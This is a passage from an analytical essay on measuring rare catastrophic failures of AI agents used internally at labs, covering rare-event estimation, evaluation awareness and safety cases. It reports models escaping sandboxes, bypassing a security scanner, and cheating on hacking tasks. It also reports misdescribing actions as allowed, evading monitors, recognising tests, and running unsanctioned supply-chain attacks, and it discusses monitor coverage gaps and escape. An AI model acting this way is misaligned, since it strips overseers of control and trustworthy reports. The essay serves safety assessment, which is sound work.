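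Jones and colleagues also ran a test closer to the concerns about internal deployment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy its own weights elsewhere, under 100,000 system prompts that gave it different jobs and personalities. They tried to forecast what share of the prompts would make it choose the bad option, using samples in which none had. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

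Such errors are tolerable for an early warning but too large for deciding whether a risk is 0.5 or 2 percent. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as those in use. Jones and colleagues checked it only up to a thousandfold increase, and going from 1,000 test sessions to ten million is a ten-thousandfold increase. The method also needs at least ten queries with a measurable probability. In the experiment that sampled full answers, some substances had fewer than ten such queries after 100 answers each, so the team had to collect 500. A developer that runs an agent hundreds of times on each task and never sees it try to copy its weights has no measurable probabilities to fit a line to.

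### Estimating from inside the model

When an event is too rare to show up in a sample of practical size, its probability has to be estimated another way. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center tested estimation methods on a problem small enough that they could know the right answers. They used language models with one, two and four layers, tiny by commercial standards, and asked how often random input would make a model produce one particular token (a word or piece of a word). They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs for each of eight types of text and found tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

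In one family of methods, importance sampling, testers search for inputs that trigger the output, test them far more often than they would naturally occur, and correct the estimate for the difference. For example, suppose a certain kind of input occurs once in a million sessions but makes up half of the test set. Each failure on such an input then counts as two millionths of a failure. If 5 percent of the tests fail, all on these inputs, the estimated rate in normal use is 1 in 10 million.

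The weakness is that the tester has to find the trigger. Wu and Hilton's extreme example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, or scrambled code, of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, although the probability of getting that code is easy to calculate. The trigger could be just as hard to find in a misaligned model that acts only on a signal that testing has ended.

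The alternative to importance sampling uses the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an output. It splits each set of activations into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,000 real runs yield about 4 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare token. This method works without finding an input that triggers the token, but it assumes the two parts are independent, which they may not be. In the experiments, importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods did better than ordinary sampling.

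Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same three models and found reasons to doubt that ranking. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no trigger and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had removed the zeros by adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer could not do this for a real risk whose probability is unknown. The recombination method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest events.

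Parulekar and Liu's own method divides one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats this until some produce it. If one in ten is kept in each of nine rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. The altered copies have to remain realistic, so the method relies on a statistical description of normal activations. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to errors in that description.

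On a score that penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method was more accurate than recombination on two of the three models and about as accurate on the third. On a score that penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination did better because it tended to overestimate. The heavier penalty seems right for a limit on severe failure, since an overestimate wastes a company's time but an underestimate could seriously harm other people. But a method that overestimates most for the rarest events may also make a strict limit impossible to meet, however safe the model is.

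A single token from a four-layer model is very different from an agent breaking into a server. Parulekar and Liu describe another 2026 method, by Angell and colleagues, that deals with whole answers. It alters a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, collects them, and weights each by how likely the unaltered model would be to give it. Jones and colleagues had suggested this technique, called importance sampling, to make their own forecasts more efficient. But Angell and colleagues' estimate applies to one fixed query at a time, so a developer would still have to think of the dangerous queries itself. In an agent's session, the later queries depend on what the agent has already done.

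## Why a system that passes its tests can still fail in use

The formula for clean tests holds only if the tests resemble the real work, the model behaves the same way in both, and reviewers notice its failures. These conditions are hard to meet with agents that work for hours and may detect when they are being tested. OpenAI had this problem with one of its models in 2026.

### The model that kept trying

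OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. During limited, monitored internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured.

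Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI once evaluated it on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The contest's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then published its work. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

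In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, but the model then got past the scanner. It told the user what it was doing. OpenAI concluded that every step in a session can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

A test that ends after half an hour would have missed the GitHub post. A company also cannot scale up the failure rate from short tests, because the rate may rise as a session goes on. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so an agent may be more likely to break a rule in its twentieth hour than in its first.

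OpenAI paused access to the model. The company built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. It then restored limited access.

### What the replay showed

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of internal environments in which the model had previously misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model started a session with fewer restrictions than it needed. In another, it entered other machines under its user's control and tried to enter some belonging to colleagues, without a good reason. In a third, it issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but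 the command timed out. OpenAI might have graded that case as more severe if the command had run.

The replay is reasonable evidence that the safeguards now work better on failures OpenAI already knew about. But it could not include any kind of failure that everyone had missed. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these, which makes the replay an easier test than new incidents would be. And as OpenAI notes, the model doesn't always repeat the same action in a replay. If nothing bad happens, the model may have behaved better that time.

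OpenAI doesn't report how many environments it replayed. If the model made 30 serious attempts to get around its restrictions and the monitor caught them all, the upper confidence bound on the share the monitor misses would still be 9.5 percent. At that rate, about ten of every 100 such attempts in a year of real work could get through. The replay also can't show how many attempts to expect, because OpenAI chose environments where the model had already misbehaved.

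OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. This evidence is better in one respect, because it comes from real work, but it covers only what the monitor and the users detected. OpenAI made the claim on the same day that it linked its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in, a week after the break-in happened, so a serious failure can evidently go unnoticed for some time.

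### Testing on past work

A company can make its tests more realistic by drawing them from work its staff have already done. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one such test, based on 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI kept each conversation unchanged up to the final turn, then had GPT-6 Astra complete that turn in a simulated workspace.

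An automated monitor graded the results from 0 to 4. It gave 34 tasks, or 0.063 percent, a 3, meaning a reasonable user would probably not have expected the behaviour and would strongly object to it. In one flagged case, Astra read Slack messages using a credential it had no clear permission to use. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, received 73 such flags on the same tasks. Neither model received a 4, the grade for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan.

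At a rate of 0.063 percent, ten million sessions would produce about 6,300 grade 3 flags, though most would probably fall well short of a severe failure. The monitor raised no grade 4 flags in 54,218 tasks, which gives an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000. That bound still allows about 550 grade 4 cases in ten million sessions. These figures hold only if the monitor missed nothing and future work resembles the sample.

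A system that passes this test may still fail in use. Astra took over only at the last turn, so the test could not show how a conversation would have gone if Astra had handled it from the start. The employees had written their requests for earlier models, and they will probably trust a stronger one with longer and riskier work. The simulation was also imperfect. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real session from each pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

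Time limits are another source of error. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that raising the limit on computing power in its tests changed how capable agents appeared. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an example from December, in which GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed. GPT-6 Astra's median time was 42.6 hours, so a test that stopped after a day would have missed at least half of its successes.

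The same test probably exaggerated the danger in other ways. The network had no security staff to respond to an attack, and a set-up error gave the models more access than AISI intended. The test also shows how quickly a result goes out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, so a company that relied on those results would have badly underestimated the next model.

### Failures that graders miss

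A grader that checks only the final answer can record a failure as a success. AISI gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models hacking tasks with clear rules, and all five tried to cheat. According to The Decoder, they did so in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs. Asking the models about it afterwards helped only partly. AISI found that when they acknowledged an action it counted as cheating, they often said the action was allowed.

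Graders can learn more from a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while it works. OpenAI's monitor relies on this reasoning, but Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in it. Astra also sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. Because it was following instructions, this doesn't show that Astra hides its failures in ordinary work. Still, a drop in flags could partly reflect a drop in what the monitor can detect.

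To correct for failures that graders miss, a company has to know what share they miss. It can find out by running the grader on known failures. Anthropic did something similar after four incidents in which a misconfigured hacking test connected Claude to the open internet. It scanned a large collection of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

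That is reassuring, but finding four out of four is statistically compatible with missing up to 53 percent of such incidents. A company could get a much tighter bound by planting several hundred failures among its transcripts. If the grader found all of 299 planted failures, the company could conclude that the grader misses less than 1 percent, but only of failures similar to the planted ones. The company may not know what failures to plant to test for research sabotage.

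### Models that recognise a test

Even a realistic test with perfect grading can mislead if the model knows it is being tested. Researchers call this knowledge evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, to 12 models and asking up to five questions about where each transcript came from. A model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 50 percent.

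The models scored between 76 and 89 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families the newest model did best. Li and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra. They treat the scores as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted, since a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. The scores also don't show whether a model would act on what it recognised.

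How much this matters depends on what the model does when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a share *w* of its tests at random, behaves perfectly in those, and fails at its normal rate *p* in the rest. The measured failure rate is then (1 − *w*)*p*, so the company has to divide it by 1 − *w* to get the true rate. The same correction applies to the upper bound on the failure rate after 299 tests without a severe failure.

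| Share of tests recognised | True rate compared with measured rate | Upper bound after 299 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | the same | 1% |
| 50% | 2 times | 2% |
| 90% | 10 times | 10% |
| 99% | 100 times | over 99% |

Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. OpenAI reports that, at the highest reasoning setting, the model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 50.6 percent of samples. Taken at face value, that would put Astra in the second row of the table. But a model may recognise a test without writing it down, and Transformer points out that Astra puts less of its thinking into words than earlier models did, so the true rate may be higher. Astra is also probably better at recognising some tests than others. A scene that offers an easy chance to commit sabotage may look more contrived than a routine coding task, and the model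 would then be more likely to recognise the tests that matter most.

In one of Apollo's simulations, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate about 200 times lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because there was so much evaluation awareness and only three days of testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that another outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a frontier model because it mentioned being in a test so often.

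Some findings suggest that the problem is smaller than these figures imply. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

OpenAI's data fit this view fairly well. In its simulation of past work, Astra mentioned a test in 9.6 percent of tasks and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer grade 3 flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports the claim that Astra is the better behaved model on such tasks, but it is weaker support for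 any particular failure rate, because both models' rates could look too low if they recognized tests without saying so.

Counting mentions of tests is therefore not enough. A company would do better to change how test-like a scenario looks, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the company has some reason to trust the original rate.

### Attacks in AISI's simulations

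Evaluation awareness can also make a measured rate too high, if a model does something harmful because it thinks the situation isn't real. The most alarming results so far for Astra may be too high for this reason. AISI tested a pre-release version on difficult hacking challenges and watched whether it would attack outsiders to solve them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none.

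These rates do not describe ordinary use. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) based its scenarios on real incidents, including one in AISI's own testing. In that incident, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations while AISI was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. Most of the new scenarios began after a long series of failed attempts, with internet access apparently left on by accident. AISI also switched off the OpenAI classifiers that would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. Other AI models simulated everything that Astra touched, so no real software was at risk.

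Some runs used up their budget before the model had finished an attack, so in this respect the figures may be too low.

To turn 29.2 percent into a rate for internal deployment, we would need to know how often sessions put the model in a situation like AISI's and what share of attacks the safeguards stop. Nobody has published either number. If one session in 10,000 put the model in such a situation and the safeguards stopped 99 percent of attacks, ten million sessions would lead to about three successful attacks. With the same safeguards but one such session in 100, there would be about 290.

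The wording of the task made a large difference too. In the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks in early testing, Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs. AISI then added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and the number fell to 4 of 49. A company's real failure rate could therefore depend heavily on how carefully its engineers write instructions, which a fixed set of tests would not measure.

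Astra also asked for permission in 82 percent of runs in those ten scenarios. It always got the same automatic reply, telling it to use its best judgement, and treated this as approval in 44 percent of runs. A human supervisor might well have refused, but an agent working overnight may get no more guidance than AISI's automatic reply.

Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes used that possibility to justify an attack. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the increase over earlier models. They still find the behaviour worrying, because Astra also attacked targets it had described as probably real, and some of the errors it claimed to have found in the simulation did not exist. A model that is harmful only when it believes its surroundings are simulated can still do damage if it is wrong. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, testers had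 told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access.

In an early version of the test, which OpenAI describes in its system card, AISI found the same kind of behaviour in only 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. AISI then made the simulation more realistic and improved how it measured the model's doubts that the simulation was real. The attacks still occurred in the more realistic version, and at a higher rate, though other changes between the versions may have contributed to the increase.

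OpenAI ran a similar test and got the opposite ranking. It planted an unauthorised shortcut in some very hard hacking problems, again without cyber safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. A company that ran only OpenAI's test would conclude that Astra was much safer than its predecessor, but would conclude that it was more dangerous if it ran only AISI's. Both results may well be correct for the scenarios tested. OpenAI acknowledges that a rate of zero on two planted services is limited evidence about other tasks.

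### What real use can add

OpenAI concludes that a company should expect its tests to miss things and should therefore start with limited, monitored use. Staff then bring their own work, so test designers don't have to guess what it will be. IST makes a similar argument about Mythos Preview. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before broader internal use by agents, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only in the monitored use that followed. IST concludes that testing before deployment is still necessary but should no longer be the main means of control.

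This seems right for failures that a company can recover from. OpenAI found a kind of persistence in real use that its evaluations had missed, and then wrote tests for it. OpenAI says that improving the model on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. But AISI, which also built its simulations from incidents, warned that a full assessment requires finding failures that no earlier model has shown as well.

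Someone may suffer a failure before anyone learns from it. OpenAI quickly closed its model's post on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record entries later cited it. The harm was slight because the post contained a useful training method. Closing the post would have been just as ineffective if the model had published private data or its own weights.

Using real use to measure severe failures could do much more harm. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million sessions without a severe failure, and a model with exactly that rate would cause an average of three severe failures in that many sessions. The average is also three for any other low rate, because the number of sessions needed rises in proportion as the rate falls. Real use can't establish a low rate of severe failure without exposing people to the risk that the rate is higher.

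A monitor can reduce the harm a model does during a trial, but only if it catches and blocks the harmful actions. A model that can recognise a test may also recognise that it is being monitored. Before starting a trial in which the model could escape permanently, the company needs good reasons to expect that it won't.

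## Arguing that the risk is low when it cannot be measured

A company can set out those reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The writer splits the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with a test, a security review or a record of past use.

Suppose a developer wants to show that there is less than a 1 percent chance that its model will copy its weights to outside computers within a year. To do this, the model has to try, get past the security controls and finish before anyone stops it. If the developer puts the chances of these steps at 10, 20 and 30 percent, the chance of all three is 0.6 percent. The second and third figures have to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. A model that tries to escape may be unusually good at finding gaps in the controls,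 so the 20 percent has to be an estimate for such a model rather than an average one.

The probabilities of separate routes to the same harm add up instead. If the developer estimates a 0.5 percent chance that the model escapes by persuading an employee to copy the weights, the total could reach 1.1 percent. The claim would then fail, although neither route exceeds the limit alone.

### Anthropic's case of August 2026

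Anthropic's August risk report contains one of the most detailed public arguments of this kind. Its section on misalignment focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company does not intend to release Model 2, so the argument for that model is almost entirely about internal deployment.

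The harm here is a misaligned action that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. In its February report, Anthropic gave the example of a proportional increase of 50 percent or more, which would raise a 4 percent chance of a global catastrophe to at least 6 percent.

The August report lists eight pathways to this harm. Six are the ones Anthropic listed for Mythos Preview, from research sabotage to a rogue deployment inside the company. The other two are sabotage of research at other AI developers and interference with decisions in major governments. Anthropic had left those two out earlier because few outsiders could use Mythos Preview.

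Anthropic then narrows the problem. It argues that the eight pathways represent the danger well enough (Claim 7) and that the risk from misalignment somebody deliberately planted is low (Claim 8). What remains is misalignment that arose by accident, which Anthropic divides into three kinds:

- known misalignment, which it has reason to think exists, such as a model's willingness to break rules to finish a difficult task
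- unknown, severe misalignment that is pervasive, meaning that it affects a broad range of inputs and should show up in training or testing
- unknown, severe misalignment that is context-dependent, meaning that it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss

For each kind, the risk is a product of three factors:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

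Since Anthropic rates the factors in words, the figures below are invented, with harm expressed as the chance of a catastrophe.

| Kind of misalignment | What Anthropic claims | Invented figures | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low, and safeguards are likely to mitigate it | 100% × 0.5% × 10% | 0.05% |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist, and safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate the harm | 2% × 50% × 30% | 0.3% |
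| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm is low, and safeguards are likely to mitigate it | 20% × 2% × 10% | 0.04% |

The total is 0.39 percent, not counting planted misalignment or unlisted pathways. About three quarters of it comes from pervasive misalignment, where Anthropic is least confident that its safeguards would help.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi calls the formula an accounting identity, true by definition but useful only to someone who can measure the factors. That is fair, but the formula still has some use. To apply it, the company must assign every known or suspected kind of misalignment to a row, and critics can then ask which factor the low risk estimate mainly depends on.

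### The claim that carries the rest

Most of the factors depend on Claim 1, "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A model with such capabilities could work against its overseers without their noticing. It would need to plan without writing the plan down, disguise harmful actions as routine ones, and choose the right times to act. According to thezvi, Anthropic's evidence for this claim is that its models did poorly on tests of these skills.

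Anthropic's records of heavy use of its earlier models contain no sign of a model pursuing a dangerous goal. This is reassuring only if a model with such a goal would have revealed it, since the records would look much the same if the model could hide it.

Anthropic bases its argument that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" on four weaker claims. Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment "unlikely", and so does the alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations that looks for bad tendencies in a new model. Experiments with deliberately harmful training make it "somewhat unlikely", as does a review of how Anthropic trained these models. Four modest pieces of evidence can together support a stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they could fail independently. The records of earlier models and the alignment assessment could both fail if a model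 hid what it was doing.

If Claim 1 were false, the developer would have less reason to think pervasive misalignment is rare and less reason to expect its safeguards to stop it. In the invented figures, raising the chance of pervasive misalignment from 2 to 10 percent and the share of harm that safeguards miss from 30 to 90 percent would raise the risk in that row from 0.3 to 4.5 percent.

thezvi notes that Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail along with Claim 1. He thinks the claim is probably true for now, but doubts the evidence, because a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise the tests and hide its skill in them. He also objects to the claim that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment exists and is still unknown, Anthropic's methods have already missed it, so it seems odd to count on them to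 limit the damage.

Anthropic also disclosed, as thezvi notes, that training had exposed the models' written reasoning to grading pressure. This makes Claim 1 harder to rely on, because a model rewarded or penalized for what it writes while thinking may learn to leave out the incriminating parts, and monitors that read the reasoning would then detect less.

### Whether anyone would notice

Anthropic argues in Claim 5 that if a model did begin to act on a dangerous goal, the company would probably stop it before a catastrophe. For harm that the company can reverse, the argument is that the model would have to make many attempts, many of those would be monitored, the monitors would flag at least one, and staff would then deal with the problem.

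The second step depends on how much of the traffic the monitors check. According to thezvi, one monitor covers all the traffic from the agent software that most internal users rely on, but only 5 percent of some other work that involves tools. The sample is 0.2 percent for the remaining internal traffic with signs of tool use. If a monitor checks a random share *s* of the traffic and detects every harmful attempt in that share, its chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts is 1 − (1 − *s*)²⁰, which is 64 percent at 5 percent coverage and about 4 percent at 0.2 percent coverage.

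A model that chose where to act could evade the monitoring more often than these figures suggest. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough awareness of its situation could predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the system's main weaknesses, neither model mentioned these. A second stage of the system cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but thezvi points out that in two cases it also discarded most of the real alarms.

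Anthropic's recent record is a reason for caution about the third step. When the company first searched its misconfigured hacking tests, in July 2026, it went through about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four intrusions. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the search missed and that staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). This shows that a model can break into someone else's system and leave a full written record that nobody at its developer finds for seven months. The intrusions happened in tests run with an outside partner, however, so they don't show how often the monitors miss something in everyday internal work.

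The four-step argument doesn't work for an escape, because a model that succeeds on its first attempt doesn't need another. Anthropic instead argues that it would probably detect an escaped model or a rogue deployment and deal with it before it caused a catastrophe. thezvi finds this unconvincing for escape, and sees no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2 would not be very bad. His objection seems right. A company that wants to show a low risk of escape needs evidence that the model won't try or that its security will stop it, since the company's options after an escape are poor.

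### Safeguards that share a weakness

Developers often support a low estimate by pointing to several layers of protection. Suppose a harmful change to a company's code has to get past an automated monitor, an AI code reviewer and a later audit, and each misses 10 percent of such changes. If they fail independently, all three miss a harmful change 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

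Now suppose that in 5 percent of cases a shared cause defeats all three. For example, the model may have written an innocent explanation for the change, and all three may rely on that explanation. Each safeguard still misses 10 percent overall, but half of those misses now come from the shared cause. In the other 95 percent of cases, each misses about 5.3 percent on its own account, and all three miss the same change in about 0.015 percent. The total is:

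5% + 95% × 0.015% ≈ 5.01%

That is 50 times the first answer, but a company that tested each safeguard separately would measure 10 percent in both situations. The company could find the shared cause only by testing all three on the same harmful changes and counting how often they fail together.

A fourth safeguard that relied on the same explanation would leave the total at about 5 percent, however good it was otherwise. A safeguard that did not use the explanation and failed independently of the others, such as a test of what the code does when it runs, would reduce the total to 0.5 percent even if it also missed 10 percent. It therefore makes sense for a company to add a mediocre safeguard of a different kind before improving the ones it has.

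Anthropic's safeguards could fail for the same reason, because several of them rely on Claude models. According to thezvi's summary, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 monitor the agents' work, and Opus 4.8 also reviews code changes. The agents are Claude models too, so a disguised action that gets past one checker may well get past the others.

Assessments can share a weakness in the same way. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April report on Mythos Preview, splits the risk into the chance that the model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds. It describes the sources of evidence for these as "often independent", but tests of covert capabilities contribute to both. If those tests understate the model's ability to hide, Anthropic will underestimate both chances, and multiplying them will compound the error.

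### What METR accepted and what it found weak

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments since 2025. In its first review, METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, but thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not make obvious.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined a simpler predecessor of the August argument, written for Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It agreed fully about five of the eight pathways and mostly about the other three: holding back effort on safety research, poisoning training data and interfering with government decisions. It found significant problems in the reasoning, but none serious enough to overturn the conclusion.

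METR accepted two of the four supporting claims, that the alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals and that limits on the model's abilities made ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards. It mostly accepted a third, that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce such goals. It was "Uncertain" about the fourth, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment. This fourth claim is the closest February equivalent of Claim 1, on which much of the August case depends.

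One of METR's two major objections was that the alignment evidence relied on artificial tests without a thorough study of evaluation awareness, while the model continued to misbehave, for example by cheating. METR also noticed low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. Anthropic had never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of a dangerous goal, so it is hard to say what result would have changed the company's mind.

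METR's other major objection was to the evidence about capability. Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do too much on its own was a small survey of employees, which METR did not think would reliably catch new and worrying abilities. The tests of whether the model could disguise its reasoning were limited too, because nobody had trained a copy of the model to do so as well as possible. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR criticised survey evidence again and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated.

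METR also raised some smaller objections that apply to any company arguing from its previous models. Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 similar enough to Opus 4.5 for much of the older model's good record to count as evidence about the newer one. METR thought the differences in scale and training were too large for strong reassurance, and wanted experiments showing that changes of that size don't alter a model's behaviour. Anthropic had also treated reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as the main source of misalignment. METR replied that misalignment could also come from the earlier training on large amounts of text. In its April update, Anthropic lists this source and gives less weight to the record of earlier models because Mythos Preview was a bigger step up.

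METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Model 2 may never have a similar record of public use.

Reviewers can also learn a lot by questioning the developer. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR about the Opus 4.6 report. One answer revealed methodological problems in an experiment on covert sabotage and suggested that the model's true score was lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

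METR's review of the August report drew on less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who have only the document can check whether an argument is coherent, but they are much less likely to discover that an experiment went wrong.

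### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating of this risk has changed several times in 2026. In February it was "very low but not negligible", and in April, for Mythos Preview, it was "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June the summary of the Mythos 5 system card rated the alignment risk "low", until Anthropic corrected it to "very low" to match the body of the document. Nobody outside the company could have told from a definition of "low" and "very low" which rating was the mistake.

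Anthropic also changed the event that its ratings cover. Its February report included innocent mistakes that a model makes in especially high-stakes situations. The April update excluded "honest mistakes", and thezvi reports that the August report did the same. He objects that much of the damage in the events leading up to the Hugging Face attack was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. Narrowing the event should lower its risk, so an unchanged rating may conceal an increase in risk.

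In August Anthropic raised the overall rating to "low", and Axios reports that it cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic wrote in the report, which thezvi quotes, that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Thezvi agrees with the decision but is inclined to call the risk "medium". He also points out that Claim 8 already rates the risk from planted misalignment as "low", so the overall rating can't be lower than that.

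The rise therefore expresses doubt about the argument more than any change in the factors. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) show how to put a number on such doubt in *Probing the Improbable*, which uses safety arguments about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as its test case. When experts calculate a probability, they are giving the probability of the event if their argument is sound. The full risk is:

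chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound + chance it is unsound × risk if it is unsound

Suppose a company uses a safety case to estimate the risk of a severe failure at 0.1 percent, but thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the case is unsound. Without the case, it would estimate the risk at 20 percent. The overall risk is then 95% × 0.1% + 5% × 20%, or about 1.1 percent, which is over a one percent limit.

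Nearly all of that comes from the second term, so lowering the estimate in the first would barely help. The company could reduce the total more by having outsiders look for errors. If that cut the chance of an unsound argument from 5 to 2 percent, the total would fall to 0.5 percent. The company could also limit the model's permissions so that, if the argument were unsound, the risk would be 5 percent instead of 20. That change alone would bring the total to about 0.35 percent.

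The 20 percent is the hardest figure to defend. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so if the argument fails, the risk returns to what a reasonable person would have estimated without it, not to 100 percent. People disagree widely about that estimate for a new and more capable model. If it were 2 percent instead of 20, the total would be only about 0.2 percent.

Ord and colleagues say an argument can be unsound because its theory is flawed, its model of the problem is flawed, or its calculation contains a mistake. Anthropic's case could fail in any of these ways. The theory that dangerous goals leave visible signs may be wrong, the eight pathways may leave out the one that matters, or an experiment may contain an error like the one METR learned about. Given how many significant problems METR found in the February reasoning, 5 percent looks like a modest allowance for such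 flaws.

A second argument helps if it rests on different assumptions. If two arguments each had an independent 5 percent chance of being unsound, the chance that both were unsound would be only 0.25 percent. Two arguments would provide much less protection if both assumed that a misaligned model would show detectable signs of it.

### When an average is enough

Anthropic's case infers good behaviour from the absence of bad signs. Another approach is to train a model in a way that gives reason to expect honesty. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work through this idea in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which considers how an AI research agent might sabotage its work inside an AI company, for instance by producing false results.

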